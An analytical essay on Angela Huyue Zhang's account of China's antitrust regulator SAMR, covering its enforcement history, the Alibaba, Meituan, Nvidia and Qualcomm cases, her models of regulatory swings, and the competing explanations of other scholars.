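# Angela Huyue Zhang and other scholars on SAMR, China's market regulator

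## What is SAMR, and what did Zhang's first book say about Chinese antitrust?

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) is the Chinese government agency that enforces the country's antitrust law. Antitrust law, or competition law, limits what companies may do to escape competition. It forbids rivals from agreeing on prices and dominant companies from abusing their position, for example by requiring customers to deal only with them. It also requires companies to get approval before completing a large merger. China's Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in 2008, more than a century after the first American antitrust statute, and the legislature amended it in 2022.

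For the first ten years, three government bodies shared the work. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which grew out of the old state planning commission, handled cases about prices. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) reviewed mergers. The State Administration for Industry and Commerce (SAIC), whose daily business was registering companies and protecting trademarks, handled most other misconduct. In 2018, the government combined the three antitrust units in the new SAMR.

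SAMR can investigate a company, fine it and order it to change its behaviour. It can clear a merger, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. If it has evidence that a deal may harm competition, it can demand a filing even when the companies' turnover is below the compulsory filing threshold. It has lately used these powers more. According to Slaughter and May's *蛇年回顾* (2026), the law firm's review of the Year of the Snake, SAMR issued six conditional clearances and two prohibitions between 29 January 2025 and 16 February 2026, the most intervention in the history of Chinese merger control. In one of the prohibitions, a pharmaceutical company had bought another. SAMR asked for the filing almost six years after the deal closed, then ordered the parties to undo it.

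The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explained Chinese antitrust in *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism* (2021) by examining the inner workings of the bureaucracy that enforces it. She extended this approach to technology regulation more broadly in *High Wire* (2024). The first book came out a few months after SAMR had begun acting against Alibaba and other Chinese technology companies that regulators had long left alone. Scholars have argued since then about why the agency alternates between leniency and severity.

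### Regulators without judges

Zhang uses "exceptionalism" in her title because companies almost never take China's antitrust agency to court. The statute's wording has little to do with it, since Chinese regulators used American and European law as templates. Without court challenges, the agency acts as investigator, prosecutor and judge in the same case, as she told Marquis in *Angela Zhang on why the West should pay more attention*. The contrast with the United States came up in *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism, With Dr. Angela Zhang*, a podcast from the Washington think tank ITIF. The day before the recording, an American court had dismissed the government's complaint against Facebook because the government had not made a good enough case that the company held market power. In China, hardly any dispute reaches a judge who could dismiss the agency's case.

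Companies can challenge the regulator in court. In 2014 China amended its administrative litigation law to make suing the government easier, and the number of suits rose, but large companies mostly did not sue. In the interview with Marquis, Zhang argues that this is because the antitrust unit is part of a huge ministry that works like a conglomerate, so a company that will need something else from the ministry next year has more at stake than the fine. She adds that a few Chinese companies have appealed against central authorities when the fines were more than they could bear.

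A shortage of lawsuits proves little by itself, since companies might also stay out of court because they expect to lose on the merits. Zhang's example of the luxury carmakers is better evidence. In 2014 the NDRC was investigating whether they dictated dealers' resale prices, and they responded by cutting prices without waiting for a decision that a court could review. In a review of *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism*, Kang, who practises trade and antitrust law in Seoul, identified this unusual degree of cooperation, and the discretion behind it, as one of the book's main points and raised no objection to it.

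Most of the first part of the book describes how other parts of the government, rather than judges, constrain the antitrust agencies. Zhang rejects the common Western view of the Chinese state as a monolith. Each agency brought its own mission and culture to antitrust and used cases to gain influence and rank. The NDRC had long regulated prices, so it tended to push companies to lower them. MOFCOM existed to promote trade and took a more liberal approach. SAIC ranked below both. Lawyers added to the caseload by energetically filing complaints. In her account, the result of a case depended partly on which agency handled it, which is why the 2018 reorganisation mattered. It removed the NDRC from antitrust, and many observers expected enforcement to become more about law and less about planning. Zhang's emphasis on path dependence, the tendency of an organisation to continue as it began, is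 a reason to be less sure of that.

Other ministries influence antitrust decisions most regularly through merger review. The antitrust authority consults the industry's regulators, the industrial planners and sometimes local governments, and looks for a result they can all accept. Several of these bodies have a mandate to build up Chinese industry, so a foreign company may convince the antitrust officials that its deal leaves enough competition and still face demands from a ministry worried about supplies. In each of the six conditional clearances that Slaughter and May reviewed, SAMR made the companies promise to keep supplying China or not to worsen the terms for Chinese customers. Such promises can last as long as ten years. They are roughly what an industry ministry would ask for, but they don't prove that one did, because the consultations are private.

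Zhang uses the same reasoning to explain why foreign companies have complained of unfair treatment. Other ministries protect state-owned companies, and for years a central policy told regulators to be tolerant and cautious towards Chinese internet companies. Foreign companies had neither protection, so a small and ambitious bureau found them easier to pursue. Zhang told ITIF that she did not believe the agency had a grand national plan to target foreigners. She also warned that claims of discrimination are very hard to check, because the agencies disclose little and nobody challenges them. That difficulty weakens both the foreign companies' complaints and any confident denial of them, including Zhang's own.

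### Public shaming: the telecom case of 2011

A bureau that cannot win an argument inside the government can appeal to people outside it. Zhang's example is the investigation of China Telecom and China Unicom, two of the country's largest state-owned companies. The NDRC's antitrust officials had investigated them for about six months without telling the public. They wanted to succeed partly because a win against state giants would show the world that the new law applied to everyone. But their unit was small, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), whose job was to make the telecom sector grow, supported the companies and lobbied against the case. The officials could not move it forward.

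In 2011 the NDRC's antitrust officials announced their investigation of the telecom companies on China Central Television, which surprised the other ministries. The public disliked the telecom monopolies and strongly supported the regulators. MIIT responded through an affiliated newspaper, which attacked the antitrust officials' position, and the Chinese media called the dispute a fight among the gods. The companies, which had not taken the antitrust bureau seriously until then, offered concessions, and the NDRC suspended the case without imposing a penalty.

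Zhang concludes in the ITIF podcast that publicity was the key to the concessions. The order of events supports her, since six months of private pressure had produced nothing. But publicity only got a much stronger opponent to negotiate. When SAMR announced its Alibaba investigation in December 2020, the *People's Daily* published a supporting commentary within ten minutes, so by then the regulator had the central leadership behind it and shaming served a different purpose.

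Mergers between state-owned companies went more smoothly. The law's article on such companies is vague, and the authority cleared their larger deals without conditions. Zhang points out that the state then regulated the merged companies' prices so strictly that they lost money, which suggests the approvals were more than simple favouritism. Beijing wanted the companies to be large enough to compete abroad without charging Chinese consumers more.

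### "China Inc." abroad

The book's second part is about how Chinese companies are regulated. When a Chinese state-owned company buys a European business, the European Commission has to decide whether the buyer is independent of other Chinese state-owned companies. If it is not, the Commission in effect treats the purchase as one made by all of them and adds up their market shares. Kang calls the resulting single entity "China Inc".

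The Commission applies a bright-line test, a fixed rule about formal control. Zhang objects that voting power is a poor guide to how Chinese state-owned companies behave. The Chinese state may own two companies but lack both the means and the wish to stop them competing. She told ITIF that the commission in charge of central state assets had about 800 employees to supervise 96 enormous groups, and that it mostly issued general guidelines and controlled profits. She thought much of the corruption in state-owned companies came from the freedom this left to their managers. A test of formal control therefore catches companies that act independently.

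EU merger review also misses some purchases by Chinese state-owned companies. It covers only purchases that give the buyer control, so a state-owned company can take a minority stake without review. It can also buy through a company in which it holds less than a controlling share, since the border between state and private ownership in China is unclear. Zhang advised the Commission to screen such purchases through investment review rather than competition law. Her point about minority stakes follows from the rules, but whether state-owned companies act independently is harder to settle, because loose supervision in ordinary years does not rule out coordination when the leadership wants it.

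American courts met a related difficulty in the Vitamin C case, which began in 2005 when American buyers accused Chinese manufacturers of fixing prices and limiting supply. The Chinese government told the court that it had directed the cartel, which would excuse the companies. Zhang told Marquis that a complaint under trade law succeeds only with evidence that Beijing enforced the export limits, while an antitrust suit succeeds only if Beijing did not. Judges had focused on whether the state had compelled the companies, which she thinks is extremely difficult to find out. The Supreme Court ruled that judges need not simply accept a foreign government's statement. Zhang calls the ruling pragmatic and reads it as deference to the American executive, which can better choose between a trade remedy and an antitrust one.

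Zhang connects the two parts of the book through what she calls regulatory interdependence. The more obediently Chinese companies behave at home, the more they look like arms of the state abroad, and the harder foreign authorities press them. Pressure on companies such as Huawei and ZTE then gives Beijing a reason to press American companies in China. In a review of *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism*, Levin saw this friction between a stronger China and the liberal democracies as the book's larger subject. Zhang is hopeful because each side holds the other's companies hostage, which gives both a reason for restraint. Western governments that keep Chinese investment out are therefore giving up hostages of their own. Kang found the book's value in this ending and its advice to keep the conflict to a "limited war", and agreed that politicised measures by the West could backfire on Western companies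 in China.

### Antitrust as an answer to sanctions

The last part of *Chinese antitrust exceptionalism* covers the trade war between the United States and China, and Kwok (2024), in a review, called it a timely and significant contribution for readers trying to follow that dispute. The Anti-Monopoly Law applies to a merger between two foreign companies as long as they sell in China, which gives Beijing leverage over the deal. During the trade war China also announced broader countermeasures against sanctions, but it seldom used them for fear of the backlash. Zhang told Marquis that merger review is more targeted and flexible.

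A Chinese merger review can also stop a deal without a decision. Merger agreements have deadlines, and the deal fails if the review has not ended by then. This happened to Qualcomm's attempt to buy the chipmaker NXP in 2018 and Intel's attempt to buy the Israeli company Tower in 2023. Both cases fit Zhang's claim, but the regulator gives no explanation when a review runs out of time, and reviews can be slow for mundane reasons.

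The claim is somewhat at odds with her view that the agency has no grand plan against foreigners. Kang summarised it more bluntly than Zhang usually does, saying that China has "weaponized" the law to protect its big technology companies from American ones. Both could be true if ordinary cases follow bureaucratic habit and the leadership steps in when a case matters to relations with Washington. SAMR has since opened two cases against American chip companies that allow a partial test of this explanation.

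Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020 for about $7 billion. SAMR approved the deal that April on seven conditions, two of them secret, according to *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post of 3 December 2026. The public conditions included continuing to supply Chinese customers on non-discriminatory terms and keeping the products compatible with those of competitors. On 9 December 2024, a week after Washington tightened its export controls on memory chips and chipmaking equipment, SAMR opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had met the conditions. Nvidia's shares fell about 2.5% that day, a loss of about $89 billion in market value, according to Fortune (2024).

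In September 2025, during trade talks in Madrid, SAMR issued its one-sentence preliminary finding that Nvidia had not complied with the conditions. The statement also announced further investigation and, PBS reported, mentioned no punishment. Press accounts of the possible fine differ. Fortune (2025) gave a range of 1% to 5% of the previous year's sales in China, while Caixin Global (2025) cited the 2022 amendment, which allows up to 10% of revenue. For scale, on the $5.8 billion that Nvidia earned in China in its 2023 fiscal year, the maximum fine would be $290 million at 5% and $580 million at 10%.

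Nvidia has said in regulatory filings that the finding relates to its compliance with American export controls, which required it to supply China with less powerful products. If so, Washington prevented the company from fully keeping its earlier promise to Beijing to continue supplying China. SAMR would have a legal argument, and the export controls would have caused the breach.

The Qualcomm case concerns the company's purchase of Autotalks, an Israeli maker of chips that let cars communicate with one another and with the road. Qualcomm announced the deal in May 2023, at a reported price of $350 million to $400 million. Xinhua's *China's top market regulator says probe into Qualcomm a routine law enforcement* (2025) gives SAMR's account of what followed. On 12 March 2024 the agency told Qualcomm in writing to file the deal for review, although it was below the thresholds, and not to complete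 it without clearance. Two days later Qualcomm replied that it would abandon the purchase. In June 2025 it completed the purchase without filing the deal or informing the regulator. SAMR says that it acted on new complaints and that Qualcomm acknowledged the facts. The agency opened its case on 10 October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *China Opens Antitrust Probe of Qualcomm's Autotalks Deal* (2025) reported the probe in the context of the coming meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi.

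Well before that, according to Verdict, the European Commission and British and Israeli regulators were investigating the Autotalks deal. Britain's competition authority, the CMA, closed its *Qualcomm Incorporated / Autotalks Ltd merger inquiry* (2024) after Qualcomm gave assurances in March 2024 that it had dropped the deal. In the United States, the FTC, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, welcomed the withdrawal and said its staff had feared the deal would harm competition in these chips. The American opposition counts against the view that the Chinese case was a mere pretext. Qualcomm's conduct, if SAMR describes it correctly, also fits poorly with Zhang's picture of companies that comply at once.

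The timing suggests the opposite. Each of SAMR's three public moves against the two companies came at about the same time as an American measure or a high-level negotiation. Washington had restricted Nvidia's best chips since 2022, so the conduct in question was about two years old when SAMR opened its case. That delay alone is weak evidence, because SAMR also let almost six years pass in the pharmaceutical merger. The truce that followed the Trump–Xi meeting is stronger evidence. The White House's fact sheet on it, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), lists among China's commitments both soybean purchases and an end to its antitrust and other investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain. Because China could trade these investigations away, they served as bargaining chips, whatever the reason for opening them.

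However, the fact sheet is the American account of the bargain, and it names neither company. The Jerusalem Post reported that more than a year later SAMR had still not announced final findings against Nvidia. The merger conditions also remained in force, although Nvidia had been able to apply for their removal since April 2026. The day before the Post's report, John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, said Nvidia's general counsel had disclosed another promise from 2020, to keep certain critical technology out of the United States. Moolenaar did not say which technology, and Reuters could not establish whether this promise was one of the secret conditions. If it was, SAMR was using merger review for industrial policy years before it opened the investigation.

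It is harder to tell where the Qualcomm case stands. Qualcomm's (2026) quarterly report for the period to 28 June does not list it in the note on legal proceedings. Slaughter and May found that SAMR imposed fines of between 1.7 and 1.75 million yuan, less than £200,000, in three recent cases of missing filings. A fine of that size alone would hardly matter to Qualcomm, which had $9.9 billion of revenue in that quarter, but an order to give up Autotalks would.

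SAMR has also used its power over deals below the thresholds to block two mergers between Chinese companies, the pharmaceutical one and a joint venture of local gas suppliers, so it does not reserve that power for deals involving American companies. But the investigations of foreign companies that Slaughter and May discussed all concerned large American groups (Google, Nvidia, Qualcomm and DuPont), and SAMR suspended the DuPont case without explaining why. Luo Wen, the head of SAMR, had said in late 2024 that antitrust enforcement involving foreign companies would proceed steadily in strategically important fields. He came close to saying officially that strategy helps decide where SAMR investigates, but his statement does not establish whether a particular American sanction prompted a particular case.

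## Why does Zhang think Chinese regulation swings between lax and harsh?

Zhang argues that Chinese regulation swings between lax and harsh because the people with the power to change policy are often the last to hear about problems. Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, developed this explanation from the campaign against China's technology companies that began in late 2020, which most writers call the crackdown. She ranked those involved in four tiers: the top leaders, the regulators, the companies and the public. She calls the theory the HAPPY model, after its five elements: hierarchy, adaptability, parochialism, pliancy and yelp. Hierarchy is the ranking itself, and Zhang thinks the other elements largely follow from it.

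### How problems stay hidden

The leaders' legitimacy depends on economic growth, social stability and nationalism, and they change policy when one of these becomes more urgent. But they are generalists and leave most decisions to specialised agencies.

Zhang calls the regulators parochial, meaning that they act out of the bureaucratic self-interest she described in her first book. Superiors decide officials' careers, so an official gains little by acting against an industry that the leaders are promoting. The anti-corruption campaign that began in 2012 has made officials more afraid of mistakes and so less willing to take the initiative.

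Companies are pliant, in that they obey direct orders but work hard to influence what the orders will be. Chinese technology companies cannot fund election campaigns, so they rely on go-betweens. Some let politically connected investors buy in early, and those investors lose money if a regulator acts. Companies also hire former officials and pay for research by academics who advise the government on new laws.

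The public has to "yelp" to be heard. A customer's loss is usually too small to justify a formal complaint, and censorship keeps grievances from spreading. Delivery workers have gone on strike to get attention, and one set himself on fire.

Regulation of peer-to-peer lending, in which websites matched savers with borrowers without a bank, went from lax to harsh. China's leaders were promoting digital business, and it was unclear which agency was responsible for the lending sites. The number of sites grew from 50 in 2011 to 2,595 in 2015. Then one of the largest, Ezubao, turned out to be a Ponzi scheme. More than 900,000 users lost almost 50 billion yuan, and protests broke out in 34 cities. The banking regulator introduced comprehensive rules in 2016, and by late 2020 regulators had all but closed the industry.

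Zhang thinks the same incentives explain the harsh phase. Once the leaders demand action, an official who held back to avoid contradicting them has to prove his loyalty, and his agency may lose part of its jurisdiction to a more active rival. Courts rarely stop an agency that goes too far. Zhang told The Wire China in 2024 that regulators therefore do both too little and too much.

### From HAPPY to the dynamic pyramid

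*High Wire* keeps the four tiers but replaces the five elements with three. Zhang calls this version the dynamic pyramid model. The book's title refers to a circus act in which acrobats form a human pyramid on a tightrope (Yan 2025, in a review of *High Wire*). Zhang defined the three elements in *How China Regulates Tech*, an interview with Hendrix (2024). Hierarchy is the system's structure. Volatility is its erratic process, in which enforcement swings from very lax to very harsh and back. Fragility describes the results. The policies address real problems, but agencies apply them so heavily that they frighten investors and cause side effects, which the leaders again hear about late.

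The HAPPY model explained one swing from lax to harsh. The pyramid model is meant to explain a repeating cycle, and its main addition is fragility. According to Zhang, regulators who remember the damage from the last campaign become reluctant to act, and investors who remember it panic at small measures. She gave The Wire China the example of draft rules on video games in December 2023. Lawyers had seen earlier drafts and the agency expected little trouble, but the market reacted very badly. Such reactions give regulators even more reason to hold back, and new abuses build up until the next crisis.

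In a review of *High Wire* for Pacific Affairs, Yeo summarizes the feedback differently, with the state using the loss of market confidence to justify further intervention. Fragile markets make officials more cautious in Zhang's version and more active in Yeo's. Both mechanisms are plausible, but a theory that allows both can fit almost any sequence of events unless it specifies when each applies.

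### Alibaba, from tolerance to a record fine

From 2015 Alibaba, China's largest e-commerce company, made merchants "choose one from two": if they wanted to sell on its sites, they had to stay off competing ones. Alibaba's rival JD.com complained to the antitrust authority. The regulators responded by applying milder statutes on unfair competition and e-commerce, and the companies paid the low fines and carried on.

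Zhang attributes this tolerance to the leaders' support for the industry. The government's annual work reports from 2018 to 2020 all called for "tolerant and cautious" regulation of platforms, companies that connect groups of users through an online service. A 2021 post on the University of Oxford's law blog suggests a more technical reason for avoiding the Anti-Monopoly Law, which is that the regulator must first define the market that a company dominates, a difficult and costly task. But SAMR did this within four months once it tried. According to Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*, SAMR spent 16 paragraphs rejecting Alibaba's argument that the market should include only sales by businesses to consumers.

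Growing dominance doesn't explain the timing either. Alibaba's share of Chinese online retail sales fell from 76% in 2015 to 62% in 2019, according to SAMR figures translated by Pekingnology. The authorities left the company alone when its share was highest. A change in political signals better explains the delay, but it doesn't show that regulators kept the leaders uninformed.

The signal came from finance. Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, ran the payment service Alipay and arranged small loans. Banks funded about 98% of these loans, so Ant earned fees while bearing little of the risk. The central bank had been drafting stricter capital rules for such companies since 2018. In July 2020, Ant dropped "Financial" from its name and presented itself as a technology company. Just before its share sale, investors valued it at about $320 billion, more than JPMorgan.

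On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of both companies, told a conference in Shanghai that state banks had a "pawn shop" mentality, and mocked the international rules on bank capital. A newspaper affiliated with the central bank published rebuttals on three days. On 31 October a committee under Vice Premier Liu He decided that regulators should treat similar financial activities alike. Two days later four financial regulators summoned Ma and published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30% of loans made jointly with banks. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai Stock Exchange halted Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history.

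Those dates are public. Zhang also writes that regulators had been withholding information and told the top leaders about the matter only after the speech. For this she cites press reports, mainly a Wall Street Journal story that Xi Jinping personally stopped the sale. This is the least certain part of her account, because nobody outside the government knows what officials told the leaders and when.

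Some of Zhang's own evidence also fits the account poorly. The central bank pursued Ant without waiting for a signal. Zhang reasonably explains that it differed from other agencies because it would have to rescue a failed lender, but this means that inertia depends on who bears the cost of a failure. The leaders had also created Liu He's committee in 2017 to keep new financial products from escaping oversight through gaps between regulators. Zhang's article does not rule out that they understood the risk well and accepted it for the sake of growth until Ant became too large.

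SAMR opened a case against Alibaba on 4 November 2020, the day after the exchange halted Ant's sale, according to its penalty decision that December. The case concerned Alibaba's purchase of shares in Intime, a department-store operator, which had begun in 2014. SAMR concluded that the purchase did not restrict competition, but penalised Alibaba for failing to file for approval. Alibaba and Tencent, the other Chinese internet giant, had made hundreds of acquisitions without filing, because no agency wanted to legitimise the companies' offshore structure. SAMR's sudden interest in an old and harmless deal fits Zhang's account of an agency hurrying to show loyalty. But SAMR had already reviewed its first merger involving such a structure in April 2020, so its policy had begun to shift before Ma spoke. A 2019 regulation and a draft amendment to the Anti-Monopoly Law from early 2020 also contained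 provisions aimed at internet markets.

About a week after opening the Intime case, SAMR published draft antitrust guidelines for platforms. The draft would have let the regulator skip defining the market in difficult cases, and it suggested that a company's data could help qualify its platform as an essential facility, meaning one that rivals cannot do without. Zhang writes that the final Platform Guidelines of 7 February 2021 dropped the provisions that companies most disliked and gave them more room to justify their conduct. She infers from these documented changes that companies lobbied successfully in the middle of a crackdown.

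Meanwhile, on 11 December, the Politburo had made stronger antitrust enforcement and limits on the "excessive expansion of capital" top priorities. On 24 December SAMR announced in one sentence on its website that it was investigating Alibaba for "choose one from two". Alibaba's shares fell by more than 13%, cutting the company's value by over $100 billion. Zhang told Hendrix that she thought SAMR had inflicted this damage deliberately, because it had never before announced an investigation by surprise. This is a sensible guess about SAMR's motive, but still a guess.

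SAMR issued its decision on 10 April 2021. The law allows a fine of up to 10% of the previous year's sales, and SAMR used 2019, the year before the investigation started, as Mondaq notes. The calculation appears in 国家反垄断局's *中国反垄断执法年度报告（2021）*, SAMR's annual report on antitrust enforcement:

455.712 billion yuan of sales in China × 4% = 18.228 billion yuan

The fine was about $2.8 billion, three times the previous Chinese record, Caixin (2021) reported. The maximum would have been 45.6 billion yuan. Slaughter and May noted that in 2015, after a 15-month investigation, Qualcomm had paid 8% of its Chinese sales, and thought Alibaba's cooperation might explain its lower rate. Alibaba had waived its right to a hearing. It accepted the fine at once although it had 60 days to appeal, according to JURIST's *China fines Alibaba $2.75 billion in nation’s largest antitrust penalty* (2021). Alibaba's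 shares rose 7%. Wolters Kluwer's *China’s antitrust penalty for Alibaba* records its executives as saying that neither the fine nor the end of exclusivity would materially affect the e-commerce business.

The fine is thus weak evidence of harshness, and Zhang's case for overreach depends more on the demands that came with it. SAMR sent Alibaba 16 further requests, which were not legally binding, on matters from search rankings and merchants' fees to complaint handling. It also asked for compliance reports for three years. SAMR and other agencies then summoned 34 technology companies and gave them a month to correct their conduct. JD.com, which had originally complained about Alibaba, promised to comply better with advertising and pricing laws as well. SAMR also enforces those laws, and Zhang concludes that it was using an antitrust case to extend its authority over the other areas it regulates.

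The central bank is a clearer example of overreach. In January 2021 it published draft rules that mentioned breaking up payment companies, although it does not enforce the Anti-Monopoly Law and that law gave no agency the power to break up a company for abusing its dominance. SAMR's antitrust bureau benefited from taking part in the campaign. It rose to vice-ministerial rank in November 2021 and was reportedly going to grow from about 40 officials to 100.

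### Meituan and the rest of the campaign

SAMR opened a similar case against the food-delivery company Meituan in April 2021 and decided it that October. It fined Meituan 3% of its 2020 sales in China, or 3.442 billion yuan, and ordered it to return 1.289 billion yuan of deposits that restaurants had paid under exclusive contracts. Caixin's *China Fines Meituan $533 Million to End Antitrust Probe* (2021) called the penalty relatively lenient. Meituan had pushed restaurants into exclusivity by charging them higher commissions and delaying their listings. SAMR treated the two cases similarly, which suggests that it applied the law with some consistency even in the middle of a campaign.

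The two fines made up about 92% of the 23.6 billion yuan that China's antitrust authorities collected in 2021. The number of monopoly cases rose by 61.5% that year, to 175, but most of them concerned unfiled mergers or local governments that had restricted competition, and these brought in little or no money. Enforcement therefore increased beyond the two companies, but much less dramatically than the total amount of fines.

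Regulators acted against other companies in July 2021. SAMR blocked a merger of two game-streaming companies, Huya and Douyu, that would have strengthened Tencent, and made Tencent give up exclusive music licences. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates data and online content, began a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after Didi listed its shares in New York. The CAC had reportedly advised Didi to delay the listing. It ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and Didi later announced that it would leave the New York exchange.

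### The easing of 2022

Zhang dates the first clear signs of easing to early 2022 and says the crackdown lasted about 18 months. By then Alibaba had lost most of its market value. In her model, the leaders relented because the damage had finally become obvious to them. The timing fits this explanation, but lockdowns and a property slump gave them other reasons to reassure business that year.

SAMR's annual report only partly supports the idea of a turn. The agency lists raising the market's expectations and confidence among its aims for 2022, which suggests it has learned that investors are frightened. But it also promises stronger enforcement in key fields and describes regular antitrust supervision of platforms as basically established. That is closer to the view of the scholar Rogier Creemers, who sees the campaign as a lasting "rectification" of how China governs platforms.

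### What would count against the model?

Zhang built her model on the crackdown, so it cannot be tested independently against the same events. She also applies it to Covid policy, private tutoring and the property market, but policy swung in all of these too. A fairer test would include industries that the leaders favoured and never targeted with a campaign. If many of them had problems as serious and complaints as strong, the model would be missing whatever triggers a campaign.

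Zhang's claim that the structure of the Chinese state produces swings would be hard to maintain if SAMR policed the large platforms for ten years with moderate penalties and no campaign. Her claim about information would fail if records showed that the leaders had received full reports on Alibaba and Ant by, say, 2018 and had decided to wait, but such records are unlikely to appear soon.

SAMR's record number of merger interventions in 2025 counts slightly against the idea that painful memories keep regulators passive. However, its two prohibitions concerned medicines and local gas supply, while the memories Zhang has in mind are of harm to technology companies. She also told Hendrix that China would regulate AI laxly "until something really bad happened". This forecast has no time limit, so it is consistent with years of lax regulation and with a crackdown after any serious accident. Only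 a harsh campaign without a preceding crisis would clearly refute it.

### Two reviewers' objections

Yan finds the model a helpful guide to a confusing series of events but thinks Zhang wasted some of her best material. Zhang collected more than 1,000 Chinese court judgments involving the big platforms but gave the findings very little space. Judgments are public, unlike the exchanges between regulators and leaders, and could have provided stronger evidence for the lower tiers of the pyramid. The book does use the courts to argue that the state gives platforms "indispensable judicial support", as the publisher's description in HKU Law's *New book by Angela Zhang* (2024) puts it. In Yan's summary, Zhang thinks that judges appear to favour the large platforms, which leaves consumers and small businesses with weak protection. A systematic count of who won before and after 2020 would have been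 much more persuasive.

Yan also objects that Zhang uses "regulation" loosely, for things that have little to do with the Western idea of it. When Yan was doing research in China more than a decade ago, internet companies kept a room for the police in their offices, and the police could stop a company's service by unplugging its connection. Yan adds that companies must now have a Communist Party branch, which in Yan's view makes regulation in the Western sense largely redundant. Zhang acknowledged in the 2022 article that Chinese practice departs from Western norms of accountability, consistency and due process. But if the Party can direct a company from inside, the four tiers leave out an important channel of control, which would also carry information upward. Zhang told The Wire China that state representatives on company boards mostly deal with content and that she would not overstate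 their power. This answers part of the objection, but does not address Party branches.

In the book's chapters on how platforms govern themselves, Zhang argues that fear of state intervention has led Chinese platforms to decentralise their internal governance to reduce conflicts among their users. Yeo accepts this and values the evidence that control under Xi is less centralised than it looks. But Yeo does not accept that pressure from an authoritarian state can make self-governance more democratic, because the companies were protecting their own operations more than their customers. Zhang could reply that she names the same motive herself, and that a procedure adopted out of fear may still give users a real say. The disagreement is then about what the procedures do. They would be democratic if users could win against the company when its revenue was at stake, and if the procedures survived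 after state pressure eased.

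## How do other scholars explain the same events?

Zhang wrote in 2022 that China stands out for how it regulates technology companies, not why. Scholars with competing explanations have focused on Beijing's motives. They disagree about what it wanted from the campaign, and some doubt that it had a single goal.

### A planned rectification

Rogier Creemers, who teaches modern Chinese studies at Leiden University, objects to both words in the phrase "tech crackdown". Writing in the specialists' forum DigiChina (2023), he pointed out that the campaign hardly touched robotics, semiconductors, biotech or corporate software, so it was not about technology in general. Beijing also did not want to get rid of the platforms, which its policy documents describe as important to China's development. Creemers calls the change a "rectification" because he thinks it is permanent, whereas "crackdown" suggests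 that business would later return to normal.

A count by the research group MacroPolo (2021) supports the first objection. Regulators had officially reprimanded 62 of China's top private technology companies, or about a quarter. Of these, 59 were digital businesses and only three made physical products, though the sample included 145 companies that made physical products. If the rest of the sample was digital, regulators had reprimanded more than half of the digital companies, so "crackdown" was a reasonable word from those companies' perspective.

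In *The Great Rectification*, Creemers (2023) identifies six goals of the campaign: managing macroeconomic risks, controlling content, responding to social concerns, correcting market imbalances, reducing foreign risks and supporting technological development. SAMR's antitrust cases mostly fall under correcting market imbalances, so an explanation based only on antitrust would miss much of the campaign.

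The goals also help to explain why Beijing tolerated such large losses. Creemers writes in The China Story's *The Dreary and the Dramatic* that Chinese policymakers find consumer internet services convenient but doubt that they strengthen the economy in a lasting way. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 put manufacturing first and expected platforms to support it, for instance with better logistics. Nearly all the listed Chinese fintech companies were also on exchanges outside the mainland, so foreigners bore more of the losses than one might expect. Zhang likewise writes that the campaign gave the government leverage to push companies towards advanced technology. But she presents this as a result of the campaign, while Creemers counts it among the aims, and the government could have used this leverage without having planned to gain it.

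Creemers and Zhang differ most over what the government knew. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a document that described abuses in the platform economy, listed what regulators should do about them and assigned the tasks to ministries. It appeared more than a year before Jack Ma's speech, which counts against Zhang's claim that bad news did not reach the top leaders. Zhang could reply that a general list of abuses does not show that the leaders understood their scale. She could also argue that if ministries with written instructions still left the largest platforms alone, they behaved much like the cautious regulators in her model. Even so, the document makes ignorance alone a poor explanation for the delay.

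### Political control and the Party's calendar

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, thought the investigation of Alibaba was probably warranted but did not believe the official reasons for it. In an essay that the Taipei Times (2021) reprinted, Pei asked why regulators had picked Alibaba when other e-commerce companies also demanded exclusivity. State-owned companies such as China Mobile and State Grid dominated their markets far more, and the government was merging state companies into even larger ones. Pei concluded that Beijing was protecting the Party's power, which state companies support and a successful private company could come to challenge. Ant could keep its payment business, which earned little and did not interest state banks, but was under pressure to leave the lucrative financial services that those banks regarded as theirs.

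Later events partly support this. A contributor to DigiChina from the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, reported that Ant had to sell half of its lending business to state companies. State bodies were also taking "golden shares", small stakes that can bring a board seat and a say over content. Officials had first discussed such shares in 2015 as a way for the state to give up majority ownership while keeping some control, but now used them to gain influence over private companies.

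Pei also predicted that the whole private sector would be a target, but MacroPolo's count of untouched manufacturers doesn't fit that prediction. The description of Ant as the banks' rival is also incomplete, because banks funded nearly all of Ant's loans. Pei has a stronger case that state companies were spared. The 2011 telecom investigation shows that antitrust officials could pursue state giants, but it ended without a penalty.

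A more personal, factional version of the argument is that Xi stopped Ant's share sale to hurt the family of the former leader Jiang Zemin, whose grandson had co-founded a private equity firm that invested in Ant. Creemers, who recounts this version in order to criticise it, asks why Tencent and Didi suffered if Ma was the target, and what the Party wanted control for, if it wanted control. These are good questions about the campaign as a whole, but they are less effective against the claim that Xi stopped one share sale for a personal motive. Creemers also allows that the political explanations are "not untrue", though he calls them "highly incomplete".

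Zhang objects on different grounds. She traces volatile policymaking to the Party's years of guerrilla warfare, when leaders had to react quickly to threats. She says it is not unique to Xi, although his centralisation of power may have made it worse. A habit that old can't explain why this campaign began in late 2020, though it can explain the campaign's style.

Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette explain the timing of the events by the political calendar, although Zhang's article cites their essay, *The Party Politics Driving Xi Jinping* (The Wire China, 2021), as an example of speculation about factional conflict. They considered whether bad census figures had made Xi feel a new urgency, but said Beijing had long known about its demographic problem. ProMarket summarises a similar point about inequality and gaps in regulation, which had also existed for years. The new factor was the 20th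 Party Congress, due in the autumn of 2022. Party meetings of this kind have often marked large changes in policy.

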